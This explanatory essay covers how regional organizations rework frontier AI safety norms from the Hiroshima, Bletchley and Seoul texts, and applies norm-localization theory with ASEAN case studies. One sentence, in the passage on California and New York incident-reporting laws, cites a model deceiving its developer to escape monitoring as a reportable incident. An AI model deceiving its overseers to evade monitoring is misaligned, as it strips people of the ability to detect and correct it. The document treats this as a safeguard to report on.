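# How AI safety norms change when regional organizations adopt them

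## What are the safety commitments that regional bodies receive?

AI safety norms are shared standards for what the developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and the governments that oversee them, should do to prevent serious harm. Most of the norms for the most capable models date from between October 2023 and May 2024, when the G7 governments, participants at a summit in Britain and a group of AI companies each wrote a version. Regional organizations are standing bodies of states from one part of the world, such as the European Union (EU), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union. They have since drawn on those texts to write guides, strategies, declarations and laws. The norms they adopt usually differ from the originals, and political scientists call this reworking by local actors localization.

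Some of the texts are binding, but most are not. A binding instrument, such as a statute or a treaty in force, creates a legal duty, and a court or regulator can penalize a breach. A voluntary instrument contains a promise or a recommendation, and an actor that ignores it risks its reputation and perhaps stricter rules later. The distinction is not always clear. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is not legally binding, but a company can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

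The norms concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though definitions vary a little. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), which records commitments made by companies, defines frontier models by comparison, as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), a statement by states, also includes some narrow systems with harmful capabilities. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) instead defines frontier AI by danger, as highly capable AI that could pose severe risks to public safety. The choice of definition matters most in regions far from the leading laboratories. Under a definition by comparison, a model leaves the frontier once better ones appear,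 even if it can still help someone build a weapon. Few of the norms may therefore apply in a region that mostly runs older models.

### Hiroshima and Bletchley, 2023

The G7's text came first, in October 2023. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists eleven actions that the G7 governments call on developers to take. The code is voluntary, and the developers may be companies, universities or public bodies. The actions include testing systems before and after release, reporting publicly on what they can and cannot do, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

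The Hiroshima code covers much more than catastrophic risk. Its list of dangers includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, but also discrimination, disinformation and violations of privacy. A regional body could build its entire AI policy around bias and data protection and still cite the code as its source. The G7 governments also left open how the code should be implemented: "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches". They promised to develop monitoring tools, and a reporting scheme run through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, opened in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports by June 2026, but that Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, had not.

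Twenty-eight countries and the EU made commitments to one another at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies" at home. They gave companies no specific duties, but affirmed that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The governments stated twice in the declaration that approaches may vary with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

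The EU was the only regional organization to join the declaration. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore took part as individual states, as did Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so ASEAN and the African Union received the declaration only through some of their members.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, issued before the Bletchley summit, had already described more demanding measures: risk thresholds set in advance, specific safeguards for each threshold, and readiness to pause if the safeguards were missing. At the summit, four large developers also agreed to open their models to government testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given access.

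### The Seoul commitments

In Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: nine from the United States, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France and China. Before the next summit, in France, each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it manages severe risks. The companies made these promises publicly, but not to any particular party, and nobody gained a right to enforce them.

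The commitments have six elements. The table shows a few words from the text in AGORA beside the nearest counterpart in the Hiroshima code.

| Element | Seoul commitments (2024) | Hiroshima code (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment | Test "at several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle" |
| Risk thresholds | Set levels at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" | No thresholds; systems should not pose "unreasonable risks" |
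| Mitigation | Explain how to "keep risks within defined thresholds" | Apply "appropriate mitigation" to the risks found |
| Stop condition | Promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigation fails | A general rule against systems with "substantial risks", without a trigger |
| Security of model weights | "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" | Keep weights in "an appropriately secure environment" |
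| Disclosure with outside scrutiny | "public transparency on the implementation", and an account of how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Transparency reports for "all new significant releases" |

Seoul added thresholds and the stop condition, which only work together with the other commitments. Suppose a company decides that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would pose an intolerable risk. It tests for that ability during and after training. If the model comes close, the company applies safeguards, such as filters on dangerous questions and tighter protection of the weights, then assesses the remaining risk. If that risk is still above the threshold, the company does not deploy the model, and in the extreme case does not develop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such conditional promises "if-then commitments".

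The commitments, as worded, have weak points. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. It may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

The commitments also offer less to regions where none of the sixteen companies is based. The companies promised to set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, as appropriate, the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters, and to share with these actors details too sensitive to publish. France is home to Mistral, and the Emirates to G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, but none of the companies has its headquarters in Southeast Asia, Latin America or an African Union state. The governments of countries such as Indonesia and Nigeria are therefore included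 only if a company chooses to treat them as trusted actors.

In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU also issued a declaration on cooperation (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Ministers from 27 nations went further and agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They have not finished that work, so regional bodies have received no common number or test to adopt or reject, only a request that each company produce its own.

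The ten countries and the EU also agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. These publicly backed institutes test models and research their risks. Britain founded the first in 2023, and it has no power to block a model's release. Singapore was the only ASEAN member to agree to the plan in Seoul. Kenya joined before the network first met in November 2024.

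### A promise that a body of states cannot make

The Seoul commitments are written for companies, so a regional organization cannot adopt them by signing. ASEAN and the African Union, for example, have no frontier models to withhold from deployment. To adopt the stop condition, an organization has to change who issues it and whom it addresses. If the organization can make law for companies, as the EU can, "we will not deploy" may become "developers must not deploy", and someone then has to verify the thresholds and set the penalty. An organization without that power can recommend that developers hold back. It can also urge its member states to set up a testing institute or write a national law, which shifts the focus from companies' conduct to governments'.

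A regional text that words the commitments differently is not necessarily weaker. A statute that requires companies to do half of what they promised in Seoul may constrain them more than a guide that says they "should" do all of it.

### How the original has changed since 2024

The text that regional drafters work from has also been changing. The summ
 names give some idea of the direction, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Ministers in Seoul had already stressed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. The United States and Britain did not sign the closing statement in Paris, and Anthropic called the meeting a "missed opportunity" that lacked urgency about risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in New Delhi that superintelligence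 would probably be necessary to work out new ways of governing AI, which would postpone the governance question until after the systems exist. Anthropic (2026) described a policy climate that had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic was justifying a retreat of its own at the time, so it had a reason to stress this shift, but the sequence of summits supports its description.

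A broader forum, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, opened in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member can join, including the many states that did not take part in the Bletchley or Seoul summits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres warning there that "we may be the last generation" able to set the terms of coexistence with machines.

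In the United States, individual states turned parts of the voluntary package into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), also requires the largest developers to have frameworks.

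Both laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if lives are in imminent danger. Illinois's 2026 law goes beyond the Seoul commitments on outside scrutiny by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

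Disclosure has therefore become a legal requirement to a greater extent than the other elements, including the stop condition. California fines developers for violating their own frameworks, so a company that deletes a promise to pause from its framework would seem to avoid any fine for breaking that promise.

### How far the companies have kept their word

The promise to publish a framework was the easiest to check. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and twelve of the twenty have published frameworks. Six have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM published a summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai)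 still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and the scores measure written promises, not conduct. Some omissions are still hard to excuse. No company stated a tolerance for risk as a combination of probability and severity. Amazon described its security measures over nearly three pages and named its encryption standards, while xAI and Naver gave no usable detail on theirs. A company that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 51%, which suggests that much of the shortfall is a choice. G42 came third overall and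 scored 90% for promising annual external audits. However, the researchers' organization, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, and a firm further from the frontier may find strict promises easier to make.

There is evidence that the commitments have changed behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic reports that in May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because its policy required them, and that the cost was reasonable.

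Of these commitments, the stop condition has weakened the most. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy the commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It argued that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals and loses its influence on safety. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote to the old promise allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. They add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic replaced the pause with public risk reports every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals, and made protection against states stealing model weights a recommendation to the whole industry. Williams and Freund came to accept the change because they thought an honest limit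 was better than a promise nobody would keep, but they worried that other companies would drop their pledges without adopting the added transparency.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and one reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board". Axios cautions that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who were already worried about advanced AI. However, the changes can be checked in the companies' published documents.

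The Seoul commitments leave some room for these revisions, since the signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve" if they explained the reasons in public. Anthropic explained its changes at length, but xAI did not when it rewrote its framework between February and August 2025, replacing "would" with "may" in several promises, as Stelling and colleagues document. However, only the way a company meets the commitments may evolve, and refusing to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model is itself a commitment. Even a well-explained withdrawal from it is therefore hard to reconcile with what the companies signed. By June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Under the Seoul text, a company's duty to stop depends on the risk of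 its own model, whatever its competitors do.

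## How does a norm change when a region adopts it?

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it explained itself at length. Political scientists treat explanations of this kind as evidence that a norm exists. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) give the example of the United States, which felt it had to explain why it still used land mines in South Korea because there was a norm against them. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour "for actors with a given identity". The Seoul commitments set a standard for AI developers, so a regional organization, which is a different kind of actor, cannot adopt them unchanged.

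Early research on how norms spread focused on the people who promote them. Later research turned to norm-takers, the actors who receive a norm made elsewhere.

### The life cycle and cultural match

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views on how others ought to behave, persuade a first group of governments. One such entrepreneur was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who witnessed the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, then helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for the protection of medics and the wounded. Once enough states have adopted the norm, it passes a tipping point and cascades, meaning that other governments adopt it even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. In the last stage, internalization, people stop arguing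 about the norm, just as few governments today debate whether women should vote.

The campaign for women's suffrage began in 1848 and had persuaded twenty states by 1930, about a third of those that then existed. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on land mines took off at a similar share of states, rising from 60 in May 1997 to 124 in December. Finnemore and Sikkink treat a third as the rough minimum for a norm to tip, but they admit that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict it. It also matters which states join, because some are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to the ban.

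By this measure, the norms for frontier AI are still emerging. Twenty-eight countries joined the Bletchley Declaration, about one in seven UN members, and the total would still be below a third if every EU member were counted separately. The critical states are presumably those whose companies build the most capable models, above all the United States and China. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, many norms never reach the tipping point, and the companies' retreat from the stop condition suggests that the stop condition may be one of them.

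Jeffrey Checkel used the idea of "cultural match" to explain why the same norm succeeds in one country and fails in another. He argued that a norm spreads faster where it agrees with domestic norms already present in public debate, the law and the habits of government agencies. For instance, a country that already tests medicines before allowing their sale might find it natural to test AI models before release.

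Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), found both the life cycle and cultural match accounts incomplete. He argued that writers on the life cycle had mostly studied moral campaigns in which good global norms replace bad local ones, and that they treated outsiders as teachers and everyone else as pupils. This is a little unfair to Finnemore and Sikkink, who say that domestic structures always filter international norms, most strongly in the early stages. The cultural match account gives local actors more weight, but it treats a norm's fit as fixed, whereas Acharya argued that local actors can make a norm fit.

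Researchers had already named two ways to promote a new norm. Framing means choosing language that presents an issue in a particular light, and grafting means attaching a new norm to an existing one on a similar matter, as campaigners against chemical weapons did with the much older norm against poison. According to Acharya, however, outsiders usually did the framing and grafting, and the research did not show how the older norm changed the new one.

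### Acharya's four stages

Acharya defines localization as the "active construction" of foreign ideas by local actors, who use discourse, framing, grafting and cultural selection to build "significant congruence with local beliefs and practices". He took the concept from historians of Southeast Asia. Jacob van Leur, a Dutch economic historian, had argued that Indian religious and political ideas reached the region because local rulers sought them out, not through conquest or traders. Rulers borrowed the Hindu figure of a universal sovereign, which local religion lacked, to raise their own authority, but kept the older belief that a ruler possessed an innate spiritual energy. Later historians thought he had overstated the rulers' initiative, but Acharya kept van Leur's central observation that people often borrow to strengthen what they already have.

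Localization starts with resistance. Local actors doubt that the foreign norm is useful or applies to them, and they fear for their own institutions. They get past this stage only if part of the existing order is still strong and legitimate while another part is discredited or cannot cope with new problems. They have little reason to borrow a norm if nothing seems to be wrong, and they may prefer to start again if the whole order seems to be failing.

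The next step is local initiative, in which insider proponents take up the norm and present it in terms that their own audience values. This requires credible insiders, and proponents won't be credible if others see them as "stooges" of outside forces. Acharya cites Soviet defence specialists who promoted a Western idea, non-provocative defence, by reviving a defensive tradition from Soviet history. A society's reputation for being unique also helps, since people who think of themselves as different tend to have practice in reworking imported ideas.

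In the third stage, adaptation, local actors graft the norm onto existing ones and prune the parts that do not fit. They may also adjust some of their own practices. Adaptation requires existing local norms to graft onto, and the borrowed norm must supplement the local order without replacing it. Acharya adds that pruning must be possible "without compromising its core attributes", but he gives no test for what belongs to the core. Such a test matters a great deal for the Seoul commitments, because a risk threshold does little if nobody has to stop at it. In their life cycle research, Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear and specific norms are more effective than vague and complicated ones, but a specific norm also leaves local actors less room to rework it.

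Acharya calls the last stage amplification and "universalization". Local actors build new instruments and practices on the mixture of local and foreign norms, and the local influence remains easy to see. This stage requires that some local norms stand to gain recognition abroad through their link with the foreign one. In an old example, worshippers at Thai shrines placed Buddhist deities beside the local spirits, which made Buddhism more Thai and gave the spirits a place in a world religion.

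Acharya looks for institutional change to tell whether any of this has happened in a regional organization. The organization may take on new tasks or members, or adopt new means of carrying out its tasks, such as policy instruments, voting rules and institutions.

### Two proposals to ASEAN

In the 1990s ASEAN faced two proposals to change how it handled security and its members' problems. It adopted a modified version of one and almost entirely rejected the other.

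The idea of common security came from a 1982 report by an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Its supporters wanted states to stop relying on deterrence and rival alliances and to form shared security arrangements with their adversaries. These would include confidence-building measures, such as sending observers to one another's military exercises. Supporters also linked peace between states to domestic politics. Asian officials saw the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe as the working model of common security, and between 1986 and 1990 Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders each proposed something similar for the Asia-Pacific.

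ASEAN's members thought the proposals threatened three of their practices. They avoided military cooperation within ASEAN, they officially aimed to keep outside powers out of regional affairs, and they preferred informal understandings to binding obligations. All the proposals came from outsiders, which made them less welcome. Ali Alatas, a former Indonesian foreign minister, later told Acharya, "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia."

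Then Gareth Evans, the Australian foreign minister, dropped the comparison with Europe and praised ASEAN's own record. ASEAN-ISIS, a network of think tanks from five ASEAN countries, took up the proposal and in 1991 urged governments to begin a security dialogue, which made an outside idea look local. As the network and Western scholars discussed common security, it became "cooperative security". The new version still included all powers and rejected deterrence, but it had no legal obligations and no link to domestic politics. ASEAN could graft it onto its long-standing refusal to become a military pact and an Indonesian doctrine of "regional resilience".

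The result was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in Bangkok in 1994 and brought the United States, China, Russia and Japan together with ASEAN's members. The United States and China had been wary of such a body but accepted it after ASEAN took the lead. The forum broke with the aim of excluding outside powers, which already divided ASEAN because Singapore and Thailand wanted closer defence ties with the United States. In most other respects, the forum resembles ASEAN. Members comply voluntarily, and nobody inspects them. ASEAN shows the same preference for voluntary compliance in its guidance on AI. A 1995 concept paper for the forum replaced "conflict resolution" with "elaboration of approaches to conflicts" because resolving conflicts sounded too Western and intrusive.

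Acharya counts this as successful diffusion, and it was if success is measured by institutional change. But someone who valued the European original for its inspections and human rights provisions could fairly call it a failure, since ASEAN removed the parts that let outsiders check on governments.

The second proposal followed the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which had shown how poorly ASEAN handled problems that crossed borders. Surin Pitsuwan, Thailand's foreign minister, proposed "flexible engagement", under which members would speak openly about one another's domestic affairs when these harmed their neighbours. Anwar Ibrahim, then deputy prime minister of Malaysia, had suggested a similar idea the year before. Both drew on humanitarian intervention, the norm that the responsibility to protect later grew out of. Pitsuwan narrowed it sharply by leaving out sanctions and coercion, and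 he based his case on financial crises, drugs and migration. His officials also replaced his original name for the policy, "constructive intervention", because it sounded too radical.

It made little difference. The proposal threatened non-interference, the norm that ASEAN's members credited with keeping the peace among them. S. Jayakumar, Singapore's foreign minister, called giving it up "the surest and quickest way to ruin" ASEAN. Pitsuwan had no norm to graft his idea onto, because ASEAN had never promoted democracy or human rights collectively and did not require its members to be democracies. ASEAN-ISIS was too divided to help. Pitsuwan's colleagues regarded both him and Ibrahim as agents of the West, and they feared the proposal would anger China and wreck the new forum.

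Pitsuwan dropped the term in July 1998, but ASEAN did create two new instruments: an informal peer review process to spot economic dangers early, and a "troika" of ministers for political crises. ASEAN instructed the troika to keep out of members' internal affairs, and Acharya describes it as a paper instrument.

### Displacement, decoupling and norms of a region's own

In localization the local order survives, whereas in displacement the foreign norm replaces it. Acharya cites two campaigns that Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink compared. Opponents of foot-binding in China succeeded because national reformers already wanted to improve women's position, while opponents of female circumcision in Kenya failed in the 1930s because nationalists saw the practice as part of their identity. Acharya expects localization where people find their own practices inadequate but not harmful. Localization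 and displacement can happen together. When ASEAN localized common security, it displaced its own norm of keeping outside powers away. Localization can also prepare the way for displacement much later, as people get used to the new ideas. Outright rejection changes nothing, and flexible engagement was rejected almost completely.

Decoupling is harder to recognize because it looks like adoption on paper. An organization adopts a norm's wording, and perhaps its formal structure, but doesn't change its practice. Rüland (2011), in *Constructing Regionalism Domestically*, notes that many regional bodies outside Europe have copied the names of EU institutions while leaving wide gaps between words and action. He criticizes researchers who take the copied names as proof that Europe has transformed these bodies. Telling decoupling from localization requires looking at conduct. The ASEAN Regional Forum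 changed who met and what they discussed, while the troika apparently changed neither. To judge a regional declaration on AI, one would have to find out whether it changed how anyone tests models or reports incidents.

Rüland adds two variants of localization. In "reverse localization", local actors describe a foreign norm in the language of the old order to make it acceptable. In "pre-emptive localization", outsiders soften a norm before offering it because they expect resistance. Evans did something similar when he stopped mentioning Europe. The governments behind the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration arguably did too when they wrote that each jurisdiction could follow its own approach, though they may have been thinking mainly of differences among themselves.

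Sometimes a region creates a norm of its own. Acharya (2011), in *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders*, uses the term norm subsidiarity for rules that local actors create to protect their autonomy from domination, neglect or abuse by more powerful actors. His main case is the Bandung conference of Asian and African states in 1955, where leaders around India's Jawaharlal Nehru opposed Cold War military alliances. *Alternate Norms*, a later preprint, extends the idea to regional powers that use regional organizations to build parallel norms and institutions that compete with liberal ones.

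Neglect may be the most likely motive for norm subsidiarity in AI. The Seoul commitments do not guarantee a say to governments without a frontier company of their own, so these governments have a reason to write rules on matters that the commitments do not cover.

### Does the theory explain too much?

Critics can object that localization fits any outcome. If ASEAN adopts a norm, the norm was compatible with local beliefs. If it refuses, the beliefs were too strong, and if it adopts half, that is localization. The objection has some force. Acharya's two cases differ in nearly every relevant condition. Common security had a weakened local rival, respected insider proponents, older norms to graft onto and the promise of prestige, while flexible engagement had none of these. We therefore cannot tell from the two cases which conditions mattered, or whether a norm that lacked only one would fail.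 Some of the evidence is also circular. Jayakumar's defence of non-interference is part of the evidence that the norm was strong, but it comes from the dispute that the norm's strength is supposed to explain.

The theory can still be tested, because an analyst can check most of the conditions before anyone knows the outcome. The analyst can ask whether members already quarrel over the old norm, who is arguing for the new one and whether their colleagues trust them, and which existing rules resemble it. Coe (2019) finds in *Sovereignty in the South* that regional organizations in Africa and Latin America now involve themselves in their members' domestic affairs, and that those in Southeast Asia do so much less. This difference allows a further test. If Acharya is right about the weight of local norms, a safety norm that requires inspections should meet less resistance in the African Union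 than in ASEAN.

Another complaint is that localization theory treats a region as having one set of beliefs. "ASEAN's norms" often means what its foreign ministers could agree on, and even they disagreed over flexible engagement. Acharya allows for disagreement, since insider proponents have to persuade others, but he says less about people outside the foreign policy elite.

Rüland studied Indonesia in more depth, using 83 interviews and 170 newspaper articles to examine how legislators, academics, development NGOs, business, the press and the government discussed ASEAN around the time it adopted its charter in 2008. The main participants had taken up European language about deeper and more law-based integration, though in different ways and to different degrees. They combined it with Indonesian nationalism, so European ideas became a new argument for Indonesia to lead the region. Most of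 the interviews came from an earlier project on relations between the legislature and the military, so they are a less direct source on ASEAN than they might appear.

Checkel (1999), in *(Regional) Norms and (Domestic) Social Mobilization*, found similar disunity over citizenship norms in Germany, where one might expect European norms to gain acceptance easily. A 1997 Council of Europe convention had dropped an earlier treaty's disapproval of dual nationality, an issue that sharply divided German opinion. According to Checkel, such norms enter a country when campaigners use them to pressure the government, or when officials who are unsure what they want learn from them. In Germany the norms spread but remained deeply contested.

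Scholars of contestation regard such disputes as normal, because people settle what a norm means by using it and arguing about it. Antje Wiener, the best known of them, examined the EU's move from the language of treaties to that of a constitution in *Evolving Norms of Constitutionalism in Europe* (2004). Lisbeth Zimmermann, who studies how norms are translated, follows them separately through public debate, law and implementation, since a norm can change at each step. On this view, a region may interpret the same norm differently at different stages. For example, a regional body might endorse outside testing of AI models in a declaration, a national parliament might then limit it to a few uses, and a ministry might accept the developer's own report instead.

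### Power and money

Acharya answers the objection about power most fully. He argues that American power did not decide what ASEAN adopted, because ASEAN accepted cooperative security, which Washington opposed at first, and rejected flexible engagement, which was closer to what the United States and the EU wanted. ASEAN also admitted Burma in 1997, even though the EU had threatened to block economic cooperation if it did. Economic need does not explain the rejection of flexible engagement either, since the region was in a financial crisis and had good reason to want members to speak frankly about one another's problems.

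Acharya is less convincing on the governments' own interests. Illiberal regimes such as Vietnam's and Burma's had the most to lose from their neighbours' comments, and he grants that this may help to explain why flexible engagement failed. He replies that non-interference already served to protect such regimes, so their interests were part of the local norm, and that Thailand and the Philippines stayed loyal to the ASEAN consensus against their own preferences. But if the norm protects the regimes, the norm and the regimes' self-interest predict the same result, and the case cannot show which one caused it. The loyalty of Thailand and the Philippines is also weak evidence, because ASEAN decides by consensus and the two could hardly have changed the policy alone.

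Money plays a small part in both cases, apart from the EU's threat. Finnemore and Sikkink note that bodies such as the World Bank have resources and leverage over the weak or developing states they want to convert, and a government that needs a loan may adopt a norm that fits none of its traditions. Acharya treats localization as voluntary, so his theory explains less when a norm comes with conditions.

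Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2018) explain the spread of liberal norms among international organizations with little reference to regional culture. They look at how committed member states are to such norms at home, which other organizations those states belong to, and whether an organization's rules give its staff and outside groups any influence. Someone applying this approach to AI would look at Singapore and Kenya, which belong to both the network of safety institutes and a regional body, and at the European Commission's power to propose laws. Acharya's account and theirs would lead to different forecasts for an organization whose traditions favour intervention but whose staff cannot propose anything.

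## How can one tell how much of a norm has survived?

Checking either forecast requires comparing a regional text with its original. Political scientists have developed two tools that help with this, one for splitting a norm into parts and one for grading the legal force of a rule. Both work better than counting shared words, because two texts can call for "safe AI" and mean quite different conduct by it.

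### Parts and force

Carla Winston, in *Norm Structure, Diffusion, and Evolution* (2018), splits a norm into a problem, a value, and a behaviour that the value makes appropriate as a response to the problem. In the campaign against land mines, the problem was that mines go on killing civilians after a war ends, the value was the protection of non-combatants, and the behaviour was to stop using mines. An adopter can change one part and keep the others. When ASEAN turned common security into cooperative security, it kept the problem of rival powers arming against one another but changed the behaviour from binding measures to voluntary dialogue. Winston uses the term norm cluster for a family of related combinations of these parts, so two regions can behave differently and still belong to the same cluster, even if one region's behaviour works less well than the other's.

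Winston's three parts describe what a norm asks for, but not how firmly. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, grade rules on three scales:

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds someone. The scale runs from an unconditional duty, through duties with escape clauses and phrases such as "seek to promote", down to recommendations and texts that explicitly bind nobody.
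- **Precision** is the degree to which a rule settles what conduct it requires. The least precise rules are so vague that nobody can tell whether an actor has complied.
- **Delegation** is the degree to which third parties may interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or make further rules. A court with binding decisions is near the top, and a forum for negotiation is at the bottom.

A rule can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which came out of the European security conference that Asian officials later took as a model, is moderately precise but explicitly not binding. Drafters can also soften a binding rule by qualifying its wording. The UN climate convention requires governments to act only after considering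 their "specific national and regional development priorities, objectives, and circumstances", and the Bletchley Declaration makes a similar allowance for national circumstances.

The effect of vague wording depends on who interprets it. The European Community's early competition rules were mostly imprecise, but European courts and officials had the authority to interpret them and built a detailed body of law. Without such a third party, the actors a rule governs usually interpret it themselves. Precision therefore matters most where delegation is weak, as in the Seoul commitments, under which each company judges its own models. According to *The Concept of International Delegation*, precise wording can even be a sign of weak delegation, presumably because it leaves a third party less to decide.

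A precise rule can still be lenient. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour. A limit of 55 would not slow them down, but an instruction to "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40. Similarly, an AI company could publish an exact risk threshold that no foreseeable model would reach. The three scales do not measure how strict a rule's content is or whether anyone complies with it, so an analyst has to examine both separately.

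### An invented example

In an invented example, a company promises to test each new model for its ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon, not to release any model that gives substantial help, and to have an outside laboratory repeat the tests. A regional organization then takes up the idea in a declaration that "encourages member states to share practices on serious risks from advanced AI". The table compares the two texts on the six elements of the Seoul commitments, using Winston's parts and the three scales.

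| Element | Company's promise | Regional declaration | Part of the norm that changed | Change in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test every new model for help with biological weapons | Members may compare testing methods | Behaviour | Less precise |
| Risk thresholds | Substantial help to an untrained person | "Serious risks", with no definition | Problem, now broader | Less precise |
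| Mitigation | Add safeguards, then test again | Members may compare safeguards | Behaviour | Less precise |
| Stop condition | No release if the safeguards fail | Nothing | Behaviour, dropped | Nothing left to grade |
| Security of model weights | Store weights where outsiders cannot copy them | Nothing | Behaviour, dropped | Nothing left to grade |
| Disclosure with outside scrutiny | Publish results that an outside laboratory has checked | Members may inform one another | Behaviour | Less precise, less delegation |

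The declaration keeps the value of preventing serious harm and a broader version of the problem, but it loses nearly all of the behaviour. It also addresses governments, so a developer could release the dangerous model without violating it. Unlike the promise, the declaration might help a ministry with no testing institute learn from a neighbour that has one.

Neither text creates a legal duty, so the obligation weakens only slightly, from a voluntary promise to an encouragement. Someone who compared only how binding the texts are would find little dilution and miss that nobody now has to hold back a dangerous model.

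A regional law that fined developers for failing to publish their test results would also lack the stop condition, but it would make disclosure an enforceable duty. Adding up the table's cells into a single score would hide this trade-off. Abbott and colleagues similarly caution that their own list of eight types of rule is not a strict ranking.

### What happens after two transmissions

A norm often passes through more than one set of drafters, for instance at a regional organization and then at a national ministry. Suppose, for illustration, that a norm has six elements and each set of drafters keeps any given element with probability 0.7. On average, 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 elements survive the first set of drafters and 6 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 2.9 survive both. If the losses are independent, the chance that all six survive both is 0.49⁶, or about 1.4%.

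In practice, losses are correlated, partly because the same elements may be difficult for every recipient. Suppose three easy elements each survive a transmission with probability 0.95 and three hard ones with probability 0.45, which still averages 0.7. After two transmissions, about 3.3 elements remain, slightly more than if each had survived with probability 0.7, but 2.7 of them are easy and only 0.6 are hard.

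Elements also depend on one another, so a drafter who deletes the risk threshold will probably delete the stop condition too. If the two survive or disappear independently, a working pair comes through two transmissions 24% of the time. If they always survive or disappear together, the figure is 49%, although the average number of surviving elements is the same.

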